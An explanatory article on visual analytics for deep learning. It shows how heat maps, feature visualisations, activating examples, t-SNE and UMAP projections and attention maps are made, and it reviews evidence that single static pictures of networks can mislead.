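# Visual analytics for deep learning and how it differs from static pictures of models

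## Deep networks and the pictures drawn of them

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, often many millions of them, that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. No programmer writes the rules it uses to tell a dog from a cat or pick the next word of a sentence, so the people who build a network frequently can't say why it produced a given output. Researchers have been drawing pictures of the insides of networks since at least the early 1990s to try to find out why. In visual analytics for deep learning, which is part of this work, a person explores a network through interactive displays coupled to automated analysis. It developed alongside the more familiar single figure in a paper, and many of the techniques that Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) surveyed in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* produce such figures. A static picture is an image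 of a model made with data, a method and settings that somebody fixed before the viewer saw it.

### Layers, units and activations

A network consists of layers of units, which many papers call neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear function (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The output is the unit's activation on the given input.

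For example, suppose a photograph has two pixels, with brightness 1 and 2, and a layer has three units. Unit A computes 2×1 − 1×2 + 1 = 1. Unit B computes −1×1 + 0.5×2 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Unit C computes 0.5×1 + 1×2 = 2.5. The layer's activations on this photograph are (1, 0, 2.5). They are also an embedding of the photograph, meaning a representation of it as a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A second photograph with pixels (1, 1) maps to the point (2, 0, 1.5), and a third with pixels (1, 0) maps to (3, 0, 0.5).

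The last layer turns activations into outputs. If the score for "cat" is 3A − 2B + C, the first photograph scores 5.5. During training, back-propagation calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the network's error, and training then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The same procedure can also run back to the pixels while the weights stay fixed, and two of the pictures below depend on this.

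Most image networks are convolutional. They slide a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus examined an eight-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering a patch of 7 by 7 pixels.

### Attention heads

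Most language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector (512 numbers long in the original version). The attention heads then move information between positions. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token with the key of every token in the sentence, divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies the softmax function, which converts any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output for that token is the sum of all the values under those weights. In one line, for all tokens at once:

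softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. If a word's scores against three words come out as 2, 1 and 0 after the division, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The half of the original model that reads the source sentence has six layers with eight heads in each, so every sentence produces 48 separate tables of such weights there. Between one round of attention and the next, each position also goes through an ordinary ReLU layer like the one in the toy example, only with 2,048 units.

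### Sparse autoencoders and features

Some units in a deep network respond to one identifiable kind of input, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one unit in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading hypothesis, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took as their starting point in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, is that units are polysemantic because a network represents more distinct things than it has units. It can do so by giving each thing a direction in the space of activations, and the directions can outnumber the units as long as only a few are in use at once.

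A feature is such a direction, when someone takes it to stand for one concept. In the three-unit layer above, (0.4, 0, 1) is a direction: it picks out a fixed ratio between the units and belongs to none of them alone. (Usage wobbles here. Some papers reserve "feature" for the number that measures how strongly the direction is present.)

The sparse autoencoder is a small second network for finding these directions. Researchers freeze the model, collect its activations on a large body of text, and train the autoencoder to rewrite each activation vector x as a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero. The encoder and decoder are

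f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c

where W, b, D and c are learned numbers and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the list. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training pushes down the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of f, so the autoencoder pays for every feature it switches on. An alternative, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe in their primer on the method, drops the penalty and simply sets to zero all but the few largest entries. With six features to choose from, a trained autoencoder might rewrite (1, 0, 2.5) as 2.5 times the direction (0.4, 0, 1), with the other five features at zero.

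Real lists are far longer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, split 512 units in a single-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, by Anthropic's count. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders now typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features, usually with fewer than 1% active on a given input. Some features are very narrow. One that Cunningham and colleagues found responds almost entirely to apostrophes, though not to all of them, since two other features cover the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't".

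Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. Peng and colleagues cite large evaluations in which they did worse than simple baselines. In one, covering 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier using the autoencoder's features did no better than one using the model's raw activations. This isn't very surprising, since the features are computed from the activations and can't contain more information than they do. Peng and colleagues argue that the method is useful when nobody knows beforehand which concept to look for, because it produces a list of candidates without being given any. That seems a fair reading of the results they cite, and an analyst exploring a model is in the same situation.

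### Five kinds of static picture

In their survey, Hohman and colleagues note that people often credit Zeiler and Fergus with making visualisation popular among machine-learning and computer-vision researchers. Part of the appeal was probably practical. When Zeiler and Fergus drew the first two layers of an earlier, record-breaking image network, they saw that the first-layer filters covered medium levels of detail poorly and that the second layer showed artefacts from moving the filters in large steps. They shrank the filters from 11 pixels across to 7, halved the step from 4 to 2, and got a better classifier. But visualisation research on neural networks is much older. Hohman and colleagues cite work by Craven and Shavlik from 1992, an interactive tool by Streeter, Ward and Alvarez from 2001, and work by Tzeng and Ma from 2005.

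**The attribution heat map** colours the parts of one input according to how much they matter to one output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) measures this by the gradient, which is how fast the class score changes as a given pixel changes. In the toy network, a small increase in the first pixel raises the cat score at a rate of 6.5, while an increase in the second lowers it at a rate of 2, so a map of absolute values shows the first pixel as much brighter. A map for a real network needs only one backward pass. The paper's maps show the highest-scoring class, use the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's colour channels, and average the results from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph. Other maps could show the second most likely class or keep the gradients' signs.

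Zeiler and Fergus made heat maps differently, by sliding a grey square over the photograph and recording, for each position, the probability the network gave to the correct class. In their example of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" drops sharply when the square hides the dog's face, and the most likely label becomes "tennis ball" if the ball is still visible. The size and colour of the square are settings too. In the toy network, blanking the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 3.5 and blanking the second raises it by 4, so a map of the size of these changes would show the second pixel as brighter. The maker chooses between gradient and blanking before anybody sees the map.

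**The synthesised image** starts from a unit instead of a photograph. The computation searches for the input that drives the unit's activation as high as possible, which *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) expresses as a maximisation over all images x of the activation of unit i in layer l. The weights stay fixed and the pixels move. Left to itself the search would push the pixels of the toy photograph off towards infinity, so it needs some restraint. If it maximises the activation of unit A minus half the sum of the squared pixels, it settles at (2, −1), where the activation is 6. (A negative brightness makes sense if zero stands for the average.)

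Simonyan and colleagues, building on 2009 work by Erhan and others, used this same squared penalty to draw whole classes. They started from a blank image, followed the gradient to increase the class score, and added the average training image back at the end. They maximised the raw score rather than the probability because the search can raise a probability by making every other class less likely, and using probabilities gave less distinct pictures. Later work mostly added better restraints. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several that give more recognisable images. *Feature Visualization* starts one image from random noise and optimises it for unit 11 of a layer named mixed4a. The same procedure works on one position in a grid, the whole grid that a filter produces, an entire layer or an output class, and each gives a different image. The person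 making the image chooses the target, the starting point, the restraint and when to stop.

**Activating examples** are inputs on which a unit or feature takes a non-zero or high value. To list them, one runs the network over a dataset, records the activation on every item, and prints the items with the highest values, so no images are synthesized. For unit A, the three toy photographs rank (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), with activations 3, 2 and 1. Zeiler and Fergus printed the nine strongest patches for a random selection of filters in layers 2 to 5. Beside each patch they printed a reconstruction, made by setting all other activations in the layer to zero and running the network's operations backwards to the pixels. For one filter in layer 5, the nine patches appear to have little in common, but the reconstructions highlight the grass in the background.

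For language models, the examples are snippets of text. Kim and colleagues give the illustrations of a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests misspelling. Peng and colleagues list a feature for the Byzantine Empire with examples in English, French and Spanish. The short label beside such a list often comes from an explainer, a language model that describes what the feature responds to. The choice of dataset is the easiest to forget, but the examples can only show a unit's response to what the dataset contains. The maker also decides how many examples to print, how much text to leave around the active word, and whether to include weaker activations or only the strongest.

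**The two-dimensional projection** is a scatter plot of embeddings in which each dot usually stands for one input. An embedding may have hundreds of dimensions, so an algorithm has to compute two coordinates for each dot. Principal component analysis, the older method, finds the two perpendicular directions along which the points spread out most and uses them as axes. It would draw the three toy embeddings as evenly spaced dots along the first axis, with no variation along the second, because they lie on one straight line. The other popular method, t-SNE, is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours, and its axes have no meaning of their own.

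The person who runs t-SNE sets the number of steps and a value called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. Hohman and colleagues cite work showing that the result is sensitive to such settings. The person first has to choose a layer, because the same inputs have different embeddings at each depth. One figure in the survey plots the same data at successive layers, and the groups grow more distinct from left to right. Often the person also chooses whether the colours of the dots show the correct labels, the network's predictions or nothing.

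**The attention map** shows the weights of one or more attention heads on one sentence, either as a grid with the words along both sides or as lines between two copies of the sentence. Larger weights are drawn darker. The map needs no further computation because the model has already produced the weights in processing the sentence. Vaswani and colleagues put several such maps in an appendix, all from the fifth of the six layers. One shows the lines from the word "making", with a colour for each head, and many of them lead to "more difficult" later in the sentence. Another shows only the lines from the word "its" in heads 5 and 6. A sentence of 20 tokens gives each head 400 weights, or 19,200 across the 48 heads that process it, so anyone who prints an attention map has to choose a sentence, a layer, a few heads and perhaps a single word.

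## What separates visual analytics from visualisation

Visualisation maps data to visible marks, such as dots, lines and colours, whether or not the viewer can change the result. Visual analytics adds interaction and automated analysis. The drawing technique doesn't separate the two, because all five kinds of static picture also appear in interactive programs. The hard part is deciding how much interaction and automated analysis a piece of work needs to count as visual analytics.

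### A definition from intelligence analysis

The usual definition of visual analytics is "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". It comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Illuminating the Path*, a research agenda that James Thomas and Kristin Cook edited in 2005. The agenda was part of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security chartered a National Visualization and Analytics Center to plan five years of research. The centre picked a panel of about 25 people from universities, companies and government. They held two three-day workshops, about half of which they spent with instructors who explained what intelligence analysts, border guards and emergency workers needed.

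An analyst trying to stop an attack may have immigration records, travel patterns, telephone calls and the names of suspects, with some of the material missing and some deliberately false. There is also too much to display. Most published techniques of the time could show hundreds or thousands of items, and a few could show up to a million, but one existing database reportedly held 120 billion documents. That is about 90,000 documents per pixel on a typical screen of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels.

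So a program has to sort and summarise the material before anybody looks at it. But it can't do the whole job, because nobody can describe in advance every sign of an attack that hasn't happened yet. *A Visual Analytics Agenda* (Thomas and Cook, 2006) argued that researchers had made real progress in visualisation, statistics and cognitive science separately, but had not done enough to combine them for analysts who have to apply expert judgement under pressure.

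### The process model

The 2005 definition doesn't mention automated analysis, but several overviews by the computer scientist Daniel Keim and various co-authors include it. *Visual Analytics* (Keim, Andrienko and colleagues, 2008) defines the field more narrowly, as one that "combines automated analysis techniques with interactive visualizations" so that people can understand very large and complex data sets and make decisions about them.

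*Visual Analytics: Scope and Challenges* (a 2008 chapter by Keim, Mansmann and colleagues) formalises the idea using four sets: data sets S, visualisations V, hypotheses H and insights I. An analysis is a chain of functions from S to I, drawn from four families.

| Family | Passages | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| D, preprocessing | S → S | A program cleans, transforms, selects and merges the data |
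| V, visualisation | S → V, H → V | A program draws the data or a hypothesis |
| H, hypothesis generation | S → H, V → H | An algorithm finds a pattern in the data, or a further analysis turns something seen in a picture into a hypothesis |
| U, user interaction | V → V, H → H, V → I, H → I | The analyst changes a picture, derives one hypothesis from another, or draws a conclusion |

"Hypothesis" here includes anything a data-mining algorithm outputs. In the chapter's example, four sensors record the traffic in a computer network. A program cleans and merges the records, and a mining algorithm flags possible security incidents. The analyst looks at a plot of the incidents, adjusts its parameters and notices a correlation between incidents from two source networks. She then runs a computation to find where similar incidents took place, and concludes that a worm is trying to get in from 25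 networks.

The same model applies to a question about a neural network. Suppose an image classifier labels 60 of 1,000 photographs of dogs as tennis balls, and its developer wants to know what the mistakes have in common. S contains the photographs, the correct labels, the network's predictions and the activations of one layer. A program matches these up and keeps only the dogs (S → S). A clustering algorithm sorts the 60 mistakes into groups with similar activations (S → H), and the program draws each mistake as a dot coloured by group (H → V). The developer selects the largest group, which has 40 dots (V → V). A second view shows the 40 photographs, and 38 of them contain a lawn and no ball.

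She now suspects that the mistakes are related to the lawns. To check, she has a program sort all 1,000 photographs by how much green they contain and compare the error rates (V → H). It finds 45 mistakes among the 300 photographs with lawns, or 15%, and 15 among the other 700, or about 2%. She concludes that the mistakes are concentrated in the photographs with lawns (H → I).

This doesn't yet establish that grass causes the mistakes, since people may photograph dogs on lawns from further away. So the developer repeats the analysis with new data, perhaps the same dogs with the grass painted grey. The visual analytics model includes a feedback loop for this. In the security example, the analyst repeats the process later and finds that the infection has spread much further. The developer doesn't have to wait, because the network produces new activations for any photograph she gives it.

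Keim, Mansmann and colleagues give a simpler version, with data, visualisations, models and knowledge, in *Visual Analytics: Combining Automated Discovery with Interactive Visualizations*. They also require an analyst who starts by exploring pictures to confirm her hypotheses with an automated analysis, which the functions don't require. Under this rule, the comparison of error rates was necessary. They also revise a well-known maxim for display designers, which is to show an overview first and then let the user zoom, filter and ask for details. Their version adds analysis before the overview and again after the zooming, because data sets have grown while the number of pixels on a screen has stayed fairly constant.

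### Three conditions

The functions themselves don't stop anyone from going straight from S to V to I, which is ordinary visualisation, or from S to H to I, which is ordinary statistics. Keim and colleagues rule out both in the text of "Scope and Challenges". Visualisation without automatic data analysis is outside the field. So is a well-defined problem that a program can solve alone, and there they recommend just running the program because it is more efficient. Together with the interactive interface in the 2005 definition, this gives three conditions:

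- **Automated analysis:** a program looks for structure in the data, for example by clustering them, and doesn't only draw them.
- **An interactive display:** the analyst can change what it shows while she is reasoning.
- **A question that needs human judgement:** no program can settle it alone, often because nobody can write down beforehand what a good answer looks like.

Visual analytics requires automated analysis, and for deep networks it seems best to take this as a further computation on the activations of the network being studied, such as a clustering, a projection or a gradient. A network is itself a program that analyses data, so one could argue that any display of its activations qualifies, but then every interactive picture of a network would be visual analytics and the word "analytics" would add nothing. Under the stricter reading, an attention map with a menu for choosing the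 head is an interactive visualisation, because the program only looks up weights that the model has already computed.

Keim, Andrienko and colleagues say that an interactive display should refresh within roughly 100 milliseconds. A standard analysis such as clustering can take hours, they note, so it is normal for a system to answer some requests immediately and others much later. They suggest running the slow computation in the background and using algorithms that can give lower-quality results sooner.

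Tasks differ in how much human judgement they need. *Visual Analytics: How Much Visualization and How Much Analytics?*, by Keim, Mansmann and Thomas, gives credit card approval as a task that programs do better. Its example of a task that people did better is the search for the missing aviator Steve Fossett's aeroplane in satellite images. A program can count a neural network's mistakes, but a person usually has to decide what they have in common. As programs improve, they can take over more of this work. Jarke van Wijk, who also modelled the process with equations for what a user learns from a display, has said that developers of new visualisations must explain why a program cannot extract the information automatically.

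### Neighbouring fields

Information visualisation is the field closest to visual analytics. It deals with abstract data that have no natural position in space, such as business records, social networks or most activations. Its displays are often interactive, so interaction alone doesn't separate the two fields. Endert, Ribarsky and colleagues (2018), in *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics*, illustrate the difference with houses for sale. A slider that hides houses outside a price range is information visualisation. In visual analytics, a slider might change the weights in a principal component analysis that places similar houses close together, so moving it changes the analysis itself. Endert and colleagues concede that this may baffle people who don't know the method. Some systems therefore let users move the items directly, and the program infers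 which measure of similarity they have in mind.

Scientific visualisation draws data that already have a place in space and time, typically air flowing round a wing. The data usually come from sensors, simulations or laboratory tests. A filter's responses across a photograph have coordinates too, but 512 separate activations don't, so whoever draws them has to invent some. The kind of data doesn't determine whether the work is visual analytics, though. Keim and colleagues include among its applications the study of a simulated supernova, with tens of terabytes of data per run.

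Explainable AI aims to produce an explanation of what a model does, in any form. Hohman and colleagues quote Montavon and others, who define an explanation as the collection of input features that contributed to a decision, such as pixels in a heat map or highlighted phrases in a text. An explanation like this can be printed on paper. Visual analytics can also produce explanations, often using attribution methods for its automated analysis, but developers also use it to debug a network or to choose between several working ones.

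Interactive machine learning uses a person's feedback to train a model. Endert and colleagues give the examples of a person saying that "this object is misclassified" or that two objects should not be in the same cluster. The aim is a better model, and the person might never see a plot, whereas visual analytics aims to help the person find something out and may leave the model unchanged. The fields overlap where an analyst steers a learning algorithm through a display. This is less common in practice than in theory. Endert and colleagues found that even systems that partly follow the theory typically use machine learning as a static step at the start.

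None of these borders is firm. Almost five years after the term appeared, Keim, Mansmann and Thomas admitted that people were still discussing what visual analytics was and what was new about it. The encyclopedia entry *Visual Analytics*, by Keim, Mansmann and colleagues, lists "visual data analysis" and "visual data mining" as synonyms.

There are also looser definitions. Keim, Mansmann and Thomas accept as visual analytics a program that helps people file e-mail by showing a ranking of likely folders, although people can file e-mail without it. On this view, combining analysis and display only has to make the work faster or better. In *Viewing Visual Analytics as Model Building*, Andrienko, Keim and colleagues argue that the main goal is to build a mental or formal model of some piece of reality in order to understand, forecast or control it. This would be too broad as a test, because people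 also build mental models from textbooks, but it explains why some researchers care more about what the analyst learns than about the software.

### Six borderline cases

| Case | Automated analysis | Interactive display | Question needing judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation of a projection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zoomable scatter plot | Depends on the axes | Yes | Usually |
| Live training-loss chart | Barely | No | Sometimes |
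| Notebook with static plots | Yes | No, but the author can edit the code | Yes |
| Printed atlas of features | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot that draws plots | Usually | No, but the user can ask for changes | Depends on the user |

Suppose a researcher makes a t-SNE plot after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) and joins the plots into an animation that shows the classes separating. The projection is automated analysis, and explaining why two classes separate late takes judgement. But the animation still counts as a static picture because the viewer can only watch it. Someone with a looser definition could object that viewers can pause and compare moments, and that Keim and colleagues list selection as a user interaction. That argument works for a slider over epochs linked to other views, but not for pausing alone, because turning back a page in a journal would then count too.

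A zoomable scatter plot is interactive, since Keim and colleagues include zooming in their list of interactions. If its axes come from t-SNE, it also involves automated analysis. If it instead plots the brightness of each photograph against the network's error on it, it is information visualisation. One can object that even in the t-SNE version, zooming doesn't change the computation, so the analyst can't find out whether a cluster would still appear at a different perplexity. Those who favour a looser definition can answer that this objection would also exclude established systems in which machine learning runs only once. On balance, the t-SNE version seems to be visual analytics, though only just.

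A **live training-loss chart** plots the network's error during training and adds a point after each epoch, without any input from the viewer. Deciding when to stop training often doesn't require a person either, since a simple rule can stop it once the error hasn't fallen for ten epochs. TensorBoard, the display tool that comes with Google's TensorFlow library, fits the looser view better because it is interactive. A developer can lay the curves of several models over one another, filter them and read off exact values. The chart still involves very little analysis, because averaging the error over each epoch barely processes the raw data.

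A notebook is a document that mixes code with its output. An analyst runs a clustering, looks at the plot, changes a line and runs it again. This takes her all the way from data to insight, and editing the code counts as interaction because it changes what she sees. Only the display falls short, because she can't select a cluster in the plot to see its photographs and has to write code to fetch them. The 2005 definition of visual analytics is about reasoning, so arguably it shouldn't matter where she types. It seems reasonable to say that she is doing visual analytics, although the notebook isn't a visual analytics system. If each question takes five minutes to code, she will probably ask fewer of them. A colleague who gets the notebook as a printout has only static pictures.

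Imagine a printed atlas with an entry for each of the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, showing the texts on which that feature is most active. Producing it takes a great deal of automated analysis, and reading it takes judgement and time, about 273 hours at a minute per feature. A reader can only look up what somebody decided to print. A good index would let her choose her own path through the entries, which a defender of the atlas would say is most of what people do with an interactive system anyway. But for her to look up the texts on which any two features are active together, the atlas would need an entry for every pair, or about 134 million more entries. An interactive program can compute the result for only the pair she asks about.

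A user asks a chatbot for a scatter plot of the network's mistakes, then asks it to colour the dots by background. The chatbot can also run a clustering if she wants one. Each plot is static and she acts by typing, so the display should get the same verdict as the notebook. A defender would reply that she needs no programming and that a conversation which keeps producing pictures is an interactive visual interface. If she could circle some dots and ask about them, the display would clearly qualify. Whether the chatbot meets the requirement for human judgement depends on how she uses it. She is reasoning with the display if she studies each plot and decides what to ask for next, but she leaves the reasoning to the chatbot if she asks why the network fails and accepts the answer.

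### The line in the deep-learning survey

When Hohman and colleagues surveyed the field in 2018, they focused on visual analytics for deep learning but also included new static visualisations from researchers in AI and computer vision. In their account, heat maps are static images, while visual analytics tools add interaction to help people understand a model. They searched machine-learning conferences, workshops, preprints and blogs as well as visualisation journals, because the field was young and had no obvious publication venue. They organised what they found around six questions.

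| Question | Main answers in the survey |
|---|---|
| Why visualise? | To interpret and explain, debug and improve, compare and select, or teach |
| Who uses it? | Model developers, model users, non-experts |
| What do they visualise? | The network's architecture, its learned weights, single units, activations as points in a high-dimensional space, summaries over groups of inputs |
| How? | Diagrams of nodes and links, scatter plots, line charts, study of single inputs, interactive experiments, attribution and synthesised images |
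| When? | During or after training |
| Where? | Application areas and research communities |

The survey's scope statement distinguishes static work from visual analytics, but its classification doesn't use that distinction. None of the six questions is about whether the viewer can change anything, and the only category that requires this is interactive experiments, under "how". In the survey's sample description of a typical work, model developers use t-SNE to look at the activations of a trained convolutional network for an urban planning problem. That description would fit either a figure in a paper or a system with ten linked views.

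The resulting list of 38 representative works includes both the paper by Zeiler and Fergus, with its printed patches and reconstructions, and LSTMVis, a system for networks that read text in sequence. LSTMVis easily meets all three conditions. The user selects a stretch of text where the network's internal state changes in a way that seems interesting. The program searches a large dataset for similar changes, and the user compares the matches with annotations of the text to test her hypothesis.

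Visual analytics systems are partly made of static visualisations, so leaving those out would have made the systems harder to understand. Hohman and colleagues note that projections of embeddings are often a main view in visual analytics systems and also appear as static figures in papers. Synthesised images are also used in both ways. In ShapeShop, a web program for beginners, the user picks some simple shapes, trains a small network on them and sees an image that strongly activates each class, then can change the shapes and train again. Simonyan and colleagues had earlier printed images of this kind as static figures.

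## What a single picture leaves undecided

The developer who connected her network's mistakes with lawns started from a scatter plot. She could have printed the plot and stopped there. A four-step argument gives a reason not to:

1. A static picture depends on the input, layer, method and settings as well as on the model.
2. Other defensible choices can give a different impression.
3. The picture does not show those alternatives.
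4. So the picture cannot by itself show which of its patterns belong to the model.

The two-pixel network is an example, since its gradient map and its blanking map differ on which pixel is brighter, and nothing in either map indicates what the other shows. A caption can list the chosen settings, but it can't show what other settings would have produced. Premise 3 is therefore hardly in dispute. Premise 2 needs the most evidence, because a toy network can't establish how much real pictures depend on such choices.

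The conclusion also needs some idea of what it means for a pattern to belong to the model. A reasonable one is that the pattern survives when somebody changes an arbitrary choice, and disappears when somebody removes what the model has learned. Researchers have tested pictures in both ways. (Attention maps hardly need a test, since a printed figure has room for only a few of a model's heads.)

### Projections under other settings

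In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on small artificial datasets whose structure they knew. One dataset had three round clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50 the plot reproduced the uneven spacing, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. When they put 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried reproduced the spacing well.

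They also drew 500 random points from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters, and at perplexity 2 the plot seemed to show dramatic clusters. This example is more striking but supports premise 2 less well, because the inventors of t-SNE suggested values between 5 and 50, so few people would defend a perplexity of 2. The random start can also change the plot. Points along a knotted loop came out as a circle in two of five runs at perplexity 2 and as broken curves in the other three, whereas five runs at perplexity 50 looked the same apart from flips and rotations.

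The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) compares six methods on data that, unlike the points above, came from a neural network. A language model had turned 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers. UMAP, a relative of t-SNE that pulls neighbours together more strongly, separated the larger topics more clearly. t-SNE brought out subtopics, such as individual countries. Principal component analysis produced a blur because its two axes captured only 6.6% of the variation. Someone who saw only the blur might conclude that the language model doesn't distinguish topics. All three methods are standard, so the comparison supports premise 2 fairly directly.

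The effect of the random start depends on the data. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP at its default settings on 31 datasets, 1,000 times each for the smaller ones. The number of visible clusters changed between runs on some datasets, while the plots hardly changed on others. In one of the stable cases, random points from a three-dimensional normal distribution, the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run and showed dense and sparse patches that came from noise in the sample. An analyst who saw the same patches in 20 runs could easily mistake them for real structure.

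Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that changing the perplexity doesn't always help either. t-SNE turns the distance d between two points into a weight, exp(−d²/2σ²), then divides it by the sum of the weights from the first point to all the others. If every squared distance grows by the same constant C, every weight shrinks by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ²), and the division cancels it. t-SNE sets σ so that the divided weights match the chosen perplexity, so σ doesn't change either.

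Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to about 31.64 and 31.76. The silhouette score is a common measure of how separate clusters are. It equals (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The change lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.004. But at every perplexity, t-SNE could settle on any layout for the new data that it could settle on for the original. Bergam and colleagues built a dataset of this kind from real measurements of 2,638 cells. Its t-SNE plot is hard to tell apart from the original's, but an image of the table of distances shows that its clusters are much less separated.

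A t-SNE plot can still be useful despite this limit, because adding a constant leaves the order of each point's neighbours unchanged, and t-SNE is designed to preserve neighbours. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) defends t-SNE and UMAP plots of cells on similar grounds, arguing that they can still carry information about neighbourhoods and classes even though they don't preserve distances. But many readers want the distances. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpreted the distances between clusters in projections that don't preserve them.

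Such misreadings can matter outside research. Nylund and colleagues cite a UMAP plot from an American project that aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers. The plot coloured people by self-reported race and seemed to show well-separated groups. Critics objected that it falsely implied that race is biologically determined. In the 2025 review's own plots of 3,450 genomes, principal component analysis gave a more continuous spread than UMAP or t-SNE. The review warns that UMAP and t-SNE may put a child whose parents come from different continents inside one cluster instead of between two.

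### Heat maps after the weights are gone

The best-known test of heat maps changes the model and keeps everything else the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers. They worked from the output down to the first layer in 17 phases, drawing heat maps for the same photographs after each one. A fully randomised network has lost everything it learned, so a heat map that explains what the trained network learned should change.

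Plain gradient maps did change, as did the maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient to weight the grids in the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, gave the same map throughout. Its output looks much like that of an edge detector, a simple image-processing program that uses no neural network. Someone with only the trained network's guided map would see a crisp outline of a bird and might well believe that the network was using it.

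Two further methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and the other, integrated gradients, does much the same using gradients averaged over dimmer versions of the image. With both, the outline of the bird remained visible after several phases of randomisation. The multiplication explains much of this. In an image of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit remains visible. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. When they took absolute values, the maps stayed similar. Plotting absolute values, which is common, can therefore hide a change that a reader would want to see.

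They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but could only guess on new ones, yet guided backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the digits. This method builds on the reconstructions of Zeiler and Fergus, and the paper cites theoretical work by Nie and others finding that both methods seem to recover part of the input image. The grass in Zeiler and Fergus's reconstructions may therefore come partly from the photographs themselves.

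According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the outcome of the test depends on the images. The paper uses tasks in which an image contains several objects and only one determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test by giving a visibly different map for a random network. A photograph of one bird on a plain background probably leaves too little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The 2018 result therefore does not apply to guided backpropagation in every setting, but it still shows that nobody can tell from one map whether the learned weights contributed to it.

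Some researchers now publish the results of a weight-randomisation test along with their heat maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in heat maps and, next to a few examples, reports the correlation between the maps produced before and after the weights are randomised.

### One unit, several datasets

The examples that most strongly activate a unit depend on the collection of text or images searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a 2018 language model using sentences from four sources. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most strongly activated unit 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of a particular song. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. In a sample of online novels, the top sentences described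 characters pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Any of these three lists would look convincing if printed alone.

To see how common this was, they chose 25 units at random and showed two annotators the ten top sentences for each. They mixed in sets for random directions and sets of ten random sentences, without telling the annotators which was which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units and 82% of those for random directions. But each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. The annotators also saw patterns in random sentences. Both found one in 4 of the 29 random sets, and one of the two did in another 11.

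Some patterns did hold up. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often a word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. Within a single source, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-unit pairs, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four sources, but that is still far above chance, since a pair would have to show it four times. So units can have a consistent meaning, but the top ten sentences from one source are a poor way to find it. The researchers recommend using several datasets.

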